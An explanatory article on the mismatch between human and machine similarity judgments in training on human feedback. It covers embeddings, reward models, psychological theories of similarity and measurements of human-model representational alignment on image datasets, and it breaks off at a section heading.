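# Mismatch between human and machine similarity judgments in feedback-based training

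## What are similarity judgments, and where do they enter training on human feedback?

Developers train many AI systems, especially language models, on human feedback. People say what they liked or disliked about a system's behavior, and a training procedure adjusts the system to match. People can judge only a small fraction of what a system might do, so the rest depends on how the system generalizes. It generalizes by similarity, applying what it learned from one case to other cases that it encodes in much the same way. A similarity judgment is a statement of how alike two things are, or of which pair among several is more alike. Researchers can ask people for these judgments or derive them from the numbers inside a model, and the two sets of judgments often differ.

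Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, describe a robot assistant whose overseer (the person, or people, whose judgments train or check a model) penalises it for stealing candy. The overseer also wants the penalty to steer the assistant away from other actions the overseer would count as harmful, without the assistant having to try each one first. Whether that happens depends on which actions are close to "steal candy" in the assistant's encoding. If "pocket a stranger's phone" is close, the penalty also discourages phone theft. If "buy candy" is closer, the assistant learns to avoid buying candy but is still fairly likely to steal phones.

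### How a model encodes likeness

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the first number measures how much an action involves taking things without permission, and the second measures how much it involves sweets. An overseer who cares mainly about the theft might place "steal candy" at (3, 1), "pocket a phone" at (3, 0) and "buy candy" at (0, 1). A model that uses the same two features but gives more weight to sweets might place the same actions at (1, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 3).

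Two common measures of closeness are the straight-line distance between two points and cosine similarity, which Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, define as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It equals the dot product of the lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. For the overseer's first pair, the cosine similarity is (3 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (√10 × 3), or about 0.95.

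| Pair | Overseer: distance | Overseer: cosine | Model: distance | Model: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal candy, pocket a phone | 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.32 |
| steal candy, buy candy | 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.95 |
| pocket a phone, buy candy | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

A kernel is a function that takes any two items and returns their similarity. Wynn and colleagues write it as the dot product of the two representations, which equals the cosine when every representation has length one. The kernel determines how much feedback on one action affects the predicted scores of others. In the simplest kernel method, with only one scored action to learn from, the predicted score of a new action is the old action's score times the kernel value for the pair. If the kernel uses the overseer's similarity judgments, a penalty of −10 for stealing candy becomes −9.5 for pocketing a phone and −3.2 for buying candy.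 If it uses the model's, pocketing a phone gets −3.2 and buying candy gets −9.5. The model in this example has a feature for theft but gives it too little weight.

In practice, the weights come mostly from training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer, because the two share little wording. Part of the geometry can even be arbitrary. Steck and colleagues studied linear models of the kind used in recommender systems and found that, under one common training objective, one can stretch or shrink individual dimensions without changing the model's predictions, even though the cosines between items change. In one extreme case, an allowed scaling makes the cosine between every two different items zero. A second common objective fixes the cosines, so the problem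 does not affect all linear models. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to extend to deep networks but did not prove it.

The mismatch is easier to see in text than in recommender systems. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares two statements with an original that says something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. One is a near-copy that says "illegal" and gives religion a place, and the other agrees with the original in different words. A standard text encoder gave the near-copy a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original and the agreeing statement 0.82. An encoder can also miss negation entirely. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98.

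Blair and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write 875 such triplets and tested four encoders on them. The best encoder ranked the agreeing statement first in 48.3% of cases, about as often as guessing would, and the worst did so in 6.3%. The triplets deliberately set wording against opinion, so the results show that cosine similarity relies on wording, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary text. On real votes from online deliberations, the same encoders ordered 58 to 65% of triplets correctly, and people approved more often of statements that the encoders placed closer to their own. The measure works as long as people who agree use the same words, which they tend to do.

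### From comparisons to a trained model

The penalty in the candy case scores a single action. Language-model developers more often collect preference feedback, meaning choices between two or more outputs. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, such as when comparing two poems. Judging is also easier than writing, so people can often pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

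Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on good example answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model gives any answer a single score.
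3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers of roughly the kind it was trained on.

The reward model is a language model with a small addition. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which the network reads the prompt and the answer together, and a linear layer (one weight for each number in the representation) turns the representation at the final position into the score. The score can therefore depend only on information in that representation.

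To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

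Huo and colleagues report the scores that one reward model gave to two answers about what mitochondria do. A short, correct answer got 1.23, and a wordy, inaccurate one got −0.92. The difference is 2.15, and σ(2.15) is about 0.90, so the formula predicts that people will choose the short answer about 90% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the logistic loss

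loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which Lambert also gives in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). If the person did choose the short answer, the loss on the mitochondria pair is 0.11, and training barely changes anything. If the person chose the wordy one, the loss is 2.26, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and, given enough such choices, past each other.

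Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's scores, it uses the language model's own probabilities for the two answers, relative to the starting model's, in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Where similarity comes in

Similarity first matters when a person compares two answers, because how alike they seem can affect the choice. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT gave a user two side-by-side answers so similar that the resulting label is bound to be noisy. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for similarity. If two pairs have the same gap in scores, it assigns the same probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred, whether the answers in a pair are nearly identical or have nothing in common.

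Similarity matters again when the reward model applies those choices to new answers. Because the model's last layer is linear, two answers with identical representations must get identical scores, and two answers with close representations can differ in score by at most the distance between them times the size of the layer's weights. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the fitting stage, where the representation determines which answers the procedure can tell apart. A person may see a statement and its negation as very different. If their representations are nearly identical, the reward model needs very large weights to give them clearly different scores, and those weights also affect how it scores other answers.

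Some training methods make closeness the goal itself. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards of the form

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)),

where s is the system's current state, g is the goal, φ and ψ map both into one space, and d is a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of items. The attraction is practical. A reward that arrives only on reaching the goal gives the learner almost nothing to go on along the way, while a distance tells it at every step whether it is getting warmer. But the learner is then chasing nearness as the metric defines it, and a person looking at the same state might not call it near the goal at all.

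Finally, an overseer may check whether a model's explanations resemble the ones a person would give. A model's answers can match a person's even when its explanations don't. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of early sun-centred and earth-centred models in astronomy, which predicted much the same positions for the planets but explained them in entirely different ways. Comparing explanations also takes a similarity judgment, because someone has to decide which differences between them count.

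### Similarity mismatch, and two things it is not

Similarity mismatch is systematic disagreement between an overseer's similarity judgments and a model's. It is the reverse of representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. To be aligned, the two systems have to agree on how items relate to each other. Oktar and colleagues note that if one person's experience of red were another's experience of green, it would make no practical difference so long as both found red closer to purple than to green.

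Wynn and colleagues measure the agreement by listing the similarity of every pair of items, once for each party, and computing the rank correlation between the two lists. For the three cosines in the table above, the correlation is 0.5. All of that agreement comes from the pair that both parties find dissimilar. They rank the other two pairs in opposite order, and that order determines what the machine learns from the candy penalty.

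People can agree about which acts are similar and still disagree about values. Two people might both see stealing candy and pocketing a phone as the same sort of act, while one condemns both and the other objects to neither. Oktar and colleagues call a difference in verdicts *divergence* and a difference in how two parties represent the matter *misalignment*. They note that either can occur without the other. On their account, RLHF addresses divergence by training the model to produce outputs that the people giving feedback agree with. They worry that this could leave the model's representations far from human ones and make the difference harder to detect, since the model would no longer give the answers that might reveal it. They do not measure how often this happens.

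An observer can mistake a mismatch in similarity judgments for a difference in values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery inside a courtyard, which she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so she walks to a fast-food place instead. An observer who distinguishes locked buildings from unlocked ones, and assumes that Alice does too, concludes that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues simulated this with mazes. In the hard case, the simulated walker reached its preferred goal in only one run out of three, and an algorithm that inferred only preferences inferred the wrong goal with high confidence. An algorithm that also estimated how the walker represented the maze inferred the correct goal.

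Random labelling error also differs from a similarity mismatch. A tired annotator might click the wrong button or guess between two near-identical answers. These errors fall in both directions, so they average out with enough labels. More labels of the same kind don't fix a mismatch, because a thousand more penalties for stealing candy would still spread to buying candy. Labelling the neglected cases helps, but only with those cases and others the model encodes close to them.

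The three are hard to tell apart in real data. When an annotator prefers the answer that the reward model scored lower, the label alone doesn't show whether the annotator made a mistake, wants something different from the other annotators, or sees a difference that the representation leaves out. Lambert lists whether annotator disagreement is noise or signal as an open question. More preference labels of the same kind won't necessarily answer it, but asking people directly which things they find similar would at least test for the mismatch.

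## How do people judge similarity, and is there a single human notion to match?

Asking people which things they find alike is a good test only if their answers are stable. Psychologists have collected such answers for decades, and they vary with the wording of the question, the other items in view and the person answering. But this variation is far from random, and four theories each explain some of it.

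### Distance in a psychological space

The psychologist Roger Shepard treated similarity as closeness in a space, much as engineers now do with embeddings, but derived the space from behavior. A procedure called multidimensional scaling places items as points so that pairs people find alike, or often confuse, end up near each other. In 1987 Shepard proposed that the probability of extending a response from one item to another falls exponentially with the distance d between their points:

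g(d) = exp(−kd),

where the constant k sets how steep the fall is. With k = 1, a response carries over with probability 0.37 to an item one unit away and 0.05 to an item three units away. For the overseer in the candy example, those are the distances from "steal candy" to "pocket a phone" and to "buy candy", so this overseer would extend the penalty to phone theft about seven times as readily as to buying sweets.

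Shepard also had an argument for why the curve takes this shape. *Concept Formation* quotes him as saying that anything that matters to an individual's survival belongs to a class, which fills some region of the individual's psychological space. Suppose a bird has eaten one good earthworm and meets another that looks slightly different. The first worm lies inside the region of edible things, but the bird doesn't know where the region ends. If the region has width s along a single dimension, such as length, and the first worm could sit anywhere in it, a second worm at distance d also falls inside with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 once d exceeds s. If widths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the average probability is 0.71 at distance 1, 0.29 at distance 3 and 0.13 at distance 5. Every two extra units cut it to a little over 40% of what it was, which is roughly the steady proportional decline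 of an exponential curve.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that this curve closely matches the experimental data, and even honeybees searching for sugar water follow it. But as *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out, Shepard's original law applies only to one familiar item and one new one, and only when both can be represented as points in a continuous space. An overseer's feedback usually covers many items at once, and few of them vary as smoothly as the length of a worm.

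### Shared and distinctive features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that human similarity behaves like a distance. A metric must be symmetric, giving the same distance in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which says that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia seem nothing alike. Tversky thought such cases cast doubt on the triangle inequality without strictly refuting it, while the evidence against symmetry was stronger.

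In the theory that Tversky offered instead, the contrast model, each item is a set of features. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. When the question is "how similar is a to b?", people attend mainly to a, so α is larger than β.

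An example with invented numbers shows how an asymmetry arises. Suppose the features North Korea and China share are worth 5, those only North Korea has are worth 1, and those only China has are worth 4, since people know more about China. With θ = 1, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.75 − 1 = 3.25, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.25 = 1.75. A distance or cosine between two fixed points is the same in both directions, so it can't produce both numbers.

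Tversky tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the pairs in opposite orders on a 20-point scale, and on average gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. In another experiment, 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed block letters were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the fixed comparison letter contained all the strokes of the other letter (for example, a fixed E compared with an F) and 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. The effects are modest, and Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

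The wording of the question can matter more. When Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the Germanies. People knew a great deal about the two Germanies, so that pair had many shared features and many distinctive ones, and each question drew attention to a different set. A developer who asks people how different two items are and then reverses the scale therefore won't always get the ratings they would have given if asked how similar the items are.

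Similarity judgments also depend on which other items are present. Tversky asked people which of three schematic faces was most like a neutral one. Two of the choices, a frowning face and a smiling face, stayed the same, while the third varied. When the third face was also smiling, 44% chose the original frowning face and 42% the original smiling one. When it was also frowning, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% the original smiling one. Tversky proposed that people sort the items in front of them into groups and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. On this account, when two of the choices are smiling, people group the neutral and frowning faces together because neither smiles.

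Vote-splitting could explain part of that swing, since two frowning faces compete for the same votes, but not all of it. If everyone had a fixed ranking, the 44% in one group who put the frowning face above the smiling one and the 80% in the other group who did the reverse should not add up to much more than 100%. They add up to 124%, which chance is unlikely to explain with 50 people in each group. The same check gives weaker evidence in Tversky's better-known example. Asked which country was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden when the other options were Hungary and Poland, and 60% chose Hungary when Norway replaced Poland. That makes 109%, with only 35 people in each group. Across all 20 such comparisons of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points, which is reliable but much smaller than the shift in either example.

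### Attention and relations

Robert Nosofsky's reply, in 1986, was to keep the geometry and let the axes stretch. In a simple version, the distance between two items x and y is

d(x, y) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|,

where xₖ and yₖ are their positions on dimension k and wₖ is the attention that the person gives to that dimension. The distance then goes into an exponential like Shepard's. With equal weights of 1, the overseer's distances in the candy example stay at 1 between stealing candy and phone theft, which differ only in sweets, and 3 between stealing candy and buying it, which differ only in theft. A dentist asking about the same three acts might give theft a weight of 0.1 and sweets a weight of 2. The distances become 2 and 0.3, and the order reverses without any of the points having moved.

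According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), Nosofsky showed that geometric similarity fits human judgments very well once the weights on its dimensions can change with context. But a theory that can choose new weights for every context can fit many results after the fact, and it makes predictions only when something else sets the weights in advance. Changing the weights also leaves every distance symmetric, so it can't explain why people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

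Points and feature lists both leave out how the parts of a thing relate to each other. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). An atom is like the solar system because the electron revolves around the nucleus, and it doesn't matter that the nucleus isn't yellow. People don't carry over every relation, either. They carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", because mass is part of a connected system with attraction and orbit, and heat is not. Counting shared features doesn't capture this relational structure. For example, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

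Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that ordinary similarity works the same way: people first line up the two structures and then notice the differences between matching parts. They gave participants 40 word pairs and five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could. On average, participants wrote a difference for 11.4 similar pairs, such as hotel and motel, but only 5.9 dissimilar ones, such as magazine and kitten. If differences were just the features two lists don't share, the dissimilar pairs should have been easier. In a related experiment, participants saw a picture of a man shooting an arrow at a target. They judged it more similar to a picture with a bird added in the background than to one in which the man shoots at the bird, although both of these pictures contain a bird.

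The same distinction fits the text encoders in the previous section. Given a statement, they placed a near-copy with the opposite opinion closer to it than a paraphrase that agreed with it. In Gentner's terms, the near-copy is close to a mere-appearance match, because it has the same words in almost the same places but reverses the relation that matters.

People also make surface matches, depending on the task. Gentner and Markman report that a new story tends to remind people of old stories with similar characters and objects, yet the same people often give those stories low ratings and rate stories with matching causes as more similar and as a sounder basis for inference. Under deadlines of 0.7 to 1 second, people judge by matching objects, and with more time they match relations. The deadline studies show that one person can give two different answers about the same pair, but they don't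 show that hurried annotators judge by wording, since annotators who compare chatbot answers have far longer than a second.

### Is similarity anything at all?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "similar" says very little until someone names a respect. The argument goes in steps:

1. Any two things have endless properties in common. Gentner and Markman illustrate this with a spider's web and a fishing net, which both trap prey but are also both smaller than the Taj Mahal, and both smaller than the Kremlin.
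2. Counting shared properties therefore cannot show that one pair is more alike than another, unless some properties matter more than the rest.
3. Which ones matter varies with context and interest.
4. Once someone does name the respect, the word adds nothing. To call the web and the net similar in that they trap prey is only to say that both trap prey.

The "ugly duckling theorem", which Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969, gives the second step a mathematical form. In an example with two swans and a duckling, a property is any way of dividing the three birds into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2³ = 8 properties. Two birds agree on a property if both have it or both lack it.

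| Birds that have the property | Swan 1 and swan 2 | Swan 1 and duckling | Swan 2 and duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | agree | agree | agree |
| swan 1 only | differ | differ | agree |
| swan 2 only | differ | agree | differ |
| duckling only | agree | differ | differ |
| both swans | agree | differ | differ |
| swan 1 and duckling | differ | agree | differ |
| swan 2 and duckling | differ | differ | agree |
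| all three | agree | agree | agree |
| **Agreements** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

Every pair agrees on exactly half the properties, and the result holds for any finite number of items. The duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other, unless some properties count more than others. Rejecting "is either swan 1 or the duckling" as not a real property already gives some properties more weight. If "is a swan" gets a weight of 5 and every other property keeps a weight of 1, the swans agree on 8 out of 12 of the total weight, and each swan agrees with the duckling on 4 out of 12.

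The theorem applies to machines as much as to people. An encoder that places "steal candy" close to "buy candy" is not logically wrong, so an overseer who objects must appeal to the purpose of the penalty rather than to similarity itself.

People's weightings of features vary only within limits, so Goodman's argument doesn't make similarity useless. Evolution favored creatures that could recognize classes that matter for survival, such as tigers, which is roughly Shepard's point. Gentner and Markman answer the Taj Mahal problem by arguing that people prefer connected properties, such as trapping prey and keeping still until it arrives, to isolated ones, such as being smaller than a building. Tversky has the most direct evidence that different people share a weighting. One group of 40 students listed the features of 12 vehicles, and another group of 48 rated how similar the vehicles were.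 When the listed features were weighted by how many students mentioned them and how few vehicles shared them, they predicted the second group's average ratings with a correlation of 0.87. A simple count of shared and distinctive features reached 0.72.

Those are averages over students who faced the same task, so they answer Goodman only in part. Within a task, people's weightings are stable enough for similarity to predict what they will say, but the vehicle study gives no reason to expect the same weights when the task changes.

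### How much a context image changes

Born and colleagues measured how much a machine gains from taking context into account. They started from ImageNet-HSJ, a large collection of human similarity judgments about photographs. Each participant had seen a grid of nine images and picked the two most similar to the central one. They turned each trial into six odd-one-out questions, in which a person or model must find the item least like the other two. Each question consisted of the two chosen images and one of the six rejected images, with the rejected image as the odd one out and the central image as context. They left out questions with two images from the same category, which would have been too easy, and had about a million trials for training and 126,000 for testing.

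The three images in the main example show a horse pulling a cart, a dog and a canoe. The horse-cart could go with the dog, since both pictures contain an animal, or with the canoe, since both contain a vehicle. A model without context selects the dog as the odd one out. With a deer as the context image, the human choice was the canoe, and the context-sensitive model also selects the canoe.

That model adds one component to an ordinary image encoder. It first adjusts each image's embedding with a transformation that is the same in every context and scales it to length one, which gives a vector x̃. The similarity of images i and j in context c is then

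s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ,

where A_c is a matrix that the model computes from the embedding of the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to cosine similarity. Any other matrix stretches some directions of the space and shrinks others. The model finds the most similar pair and rejects the remaining image.

In a toy version with two features, animal and vehicle, the horse-cart is at (0.6, 0.8), the dog at (1, 0) and the canoe at (0, 1). The cosine is 0.6 between horse-cart and dog and 0.8 between horse-cart and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer multiplies the animal feature by 1.5 and the vehicle feature by 0.5, the similarities become 0.9 and 0.4, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. This is Nosofsky's reweighting, except that, as Born and colleagues point out, their matrix can stretch the space in any direction, whereas human attention seems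 to work along a fixed set of axes.

They tried the method on three encoders, each in its original form and in a version fine-tuned on human similarity judgments in earlier work. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model's choice of odd one out matched the human data. Guessing would score 33%.

| Encoder | Unmodified | Fixed adjustment | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
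| DINOv2, original | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, original | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Born and colleagues summarise the relative gain over the fixed adjustment as up to 15%, though two of the original encoders gained about 17% by the same measure. In absolute terms, context added 7 to 10 percentage points. With a fixed adjustment, five of the six encoders score between 58 and 60%, whether or not they had earlier training on human judgments. A more flexible fixed transformation might do better, but the similar scores suggest that a single context-free measure of similarity has limited success on this task.

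The way the questions were built probably inflates the gain. Participants chose the two images most like a central one, rather than an odd one out. The central image, which served as the context, therefore helped define the correct answer, but the models without context never saw it. The conversion to odd-one-out questions also assumes that the two chosen images resemble each other, as Born and colleagues acknowledge. They may not, because someone might pick one for matching the central image in shape and the other for matching it in setting. The result is good evidence that a model needs the context to predict these choices, but weaker evidence about how much context changes the way people see the three remaining images.

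### Whose similarity?

Each trial in that dataset also came from a single participant, so the data cannot separate the effects of context from differences between people. People differ even when the context is the same. In Tversky's Austria question with Poland among the options, no country won a majority. When comparing simple figures that vary in shape and size, some people judge by one property and ignore the other.

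Similarity judgments vary partly with age and knowledge. Young children tend to group objects by overall resemblance, while older children sort them by a single property, such as color. Gentner and Markman note that children and other novices often rely on appearance where someone who knows the subject would see a shared structure. In one study they describe, people learned to steer a simulated ship from one control panel and then switched to another that worked the same way. They learned the new panel faster if its parts looked like the old ones, and also if they had learned a causal explanation of the procedures. Gentner and Markman suspect that people need some knowledge of the domain to benefit from such explanations. If so, a doctor and a lay annotator could disagree about which two medical answers are alike, even before they judge which is better.

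Culture should matter for a similar reason. All of Tversky's participants were Israeli college students, and the asymmetry between North Korea and China depended on which country was more prominent to them. The contrast model implies that people who know North Korea better than China would show the opposite asymmetry. Tversky did not test this prediction on another population, and neither the vehicle ratings nor the ImageNet judgments establish how similarly people from different cultures weight features.

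"Matching human similarity" can therefore mean several things. The easiest to measure is agreement with one group's average answer to one question, and most tests of representational alignment use something close to this. The vehicle study suggests that such an average is a real and fairly stable target. A more demanding aim is to match how judgments change with context, as Born and colleagues attempt. Training on feedback needs a narrower match than either, in which the model treats two cases as alike when the overseer would want the same lesson to apply to both.

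The overseer in the candy example could agree that stealing candy and buying candy are alike in most ways and still not want the penalty for stealing to spread to buying. When participants are told only to pick the odd one out, they each decide in what respect to compare the items. A model can score well on such a test and still group actions in a way that spreads the penalty to the wrong ones.

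## How is the gap measured, and how large is it?

Researchers measure the gap by giving people and a model the same items and scoring how well their similarity judgments match. They commonly collect the human judgments in one of four ways, and the choice affects what the score means.

### Asking people

The most direct method is to collect similarity ratings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps: choose a domain such as colors, show people two items at a time, ask how similar they are, and combine the answers into a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item. The work grows quickly because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 360 photographs of rocks in a study discussed below make 64,620. Researchers must also assume that one person's rating of 7 means the same as another's.

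An odd-one-out task measures similarity without asking people to rate it on a scale. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a version in which online workers saw photographs of three objects, considered the three possible pairs and picked the object least similar to the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two, so people might pair tomato and milk when the third object is a table but not when it is wine.

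This collection, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects, which make just over a billion possible triplets. People have given 4.7 million answers, so researchers have to fill in the rest. They fit a list of numbers to each object, take the dot product s(i, j) as the similarity of objects i and j, and adjust the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula

P(i and j belong together) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))].

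This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from a choice between two answers to a choice among three pairs. The fitted numbers also predict answers to triplets that nobody has judged.

In a multi-arrangement task, participants drag images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different the images seem. A single arrangement of 118 images would give all 6,903 pairwise distances. But at most three points on a flat screen can all be equally far apart, so participants can't show that four images are all equally different from each other.

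The last method is to show two pairs and ask which pair is more alike. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) used it for words and pictures. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to measuring what matters in the candy example, where how the penalty spreads depends on whether "steal candy" is closer to "pocket a phone" or to "buy candy".

### Reading and scoring the model's answers

To get a model's judgments from its representations, researchers run each item through the model, record the numbers at a chosen layer and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. In a triplet, they find the pair with the highest cosine and treat the remaining item as the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the percentage of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human choice, and guessing would score 33.3%. In a comparison of two pairs, the model's choice is the pair with the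 higher cosine, and guessing would score 50%.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two similarity matrices, one from people's judgments and one from the model's. It counts each pair of items once, as Wynn and colleagues did in the first section. It works even if the two systems use different numbers of dimensions, because it compares only the relations between items.

A high correlation can hide the one error that matters. Suppose an overseer and a model rate the six pairs among four actions from 1 to 9:

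| Pair | Overseer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| steal candy, pocket a phone | 8 | 7 |
| steal candy, buy candy | 7 | 8 |
| pocket a phone, buy candy | 4 | 4 |
| buy candy, fly a kite | 3 | 3 |
| steal candy, fly a kite | 2 | 2 |
| pocket a phone, fly a kite | 1 | 1 |

Only the top two rows differ. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair, and there are N pairs, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94.

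The Pearson correlation is 0.97, but the model puts stealing candy closer to buying candy than to stealing a phone, so a penalty for stealing candy would spread mainly to buying it. The model agrees with the overseer on the three triplets that include the kite but not on the fourth, so its odd-one-out accuracy is 75%.

In the first section, the same reversal among three actions gave a correlation of only 0.5. The kite raised it to 0.94 by adding three pairs that nobody disputes. Any test with many obviously unrelated items will raise a model's correlation in the same way.

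A model's score also has to be judged against how much people agree with each other. The odd one out is obvious among cat, dog and candelabra but not among knife, table and candelabra. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the THINGS researchers estimated this disagreement by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. If 15 of 25 people pick the table as the odd one out, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 60% of them. Over all the triplets, the best achievable accuracy, called the human reliability ceiling, was 67.2%, give or take a point. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway from guessing to the ceiling.

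The ceiling applies to a crowd's answers. One overseer may answer more consistently than a crowd, and a model that learned that person's habits could then score higher on that person's answers.

### Image models

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared dozens of image models with the THINGS judgments. A model's accuracy at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, was barely correlated (0.10) with how often it picked the same odd one out as people did. The number of parameters made no difference.

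The table gives some of their results, in percent. For the last column, they fitted a linear adjustment of each model's representations to human choices and tested it on objects not used in the fitting.

| Model and training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, unmodified | Odd-one-out, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| NASNet-L, image labels | 80.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
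| ResNet-50, image labels, standard objective | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, image labels, cosine objective | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50, no labels, SimCLR | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50, no labels, SwAV | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |

The four ResNet-50 models have the same architecture but different training objectives, and their unmodified scores range from 42.3% to 52.8%. SimCLR, which learns partly by pushing the representations of different photographs apart, matches human judgments better than SwAV, which does not, even though SwAV performs better on ImageNet.

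The effect of training data appears mainly after the adjustment. CLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied collection than AlexNet, but it matched fewer human choices until the adjustment put it well ahead. This suggests that CLIP encodes many of the properties people use but weights them differently, like the model in the candy example. After adjustment, all the models trained on captioned images, together with one trained on about three billion labelled images, scored between 60 and 61.5%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The captioned-image models scored this similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap.

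The same pattern appeared in two multi-arrangement datasets, of 118 and 144 images. The adjustment fitted to odd-one-out choices also improved the match on these datasets, which is good evidence that it captures something general about human judgments. It helped more with some concepts than others. The models represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly.

### What the models weight differently

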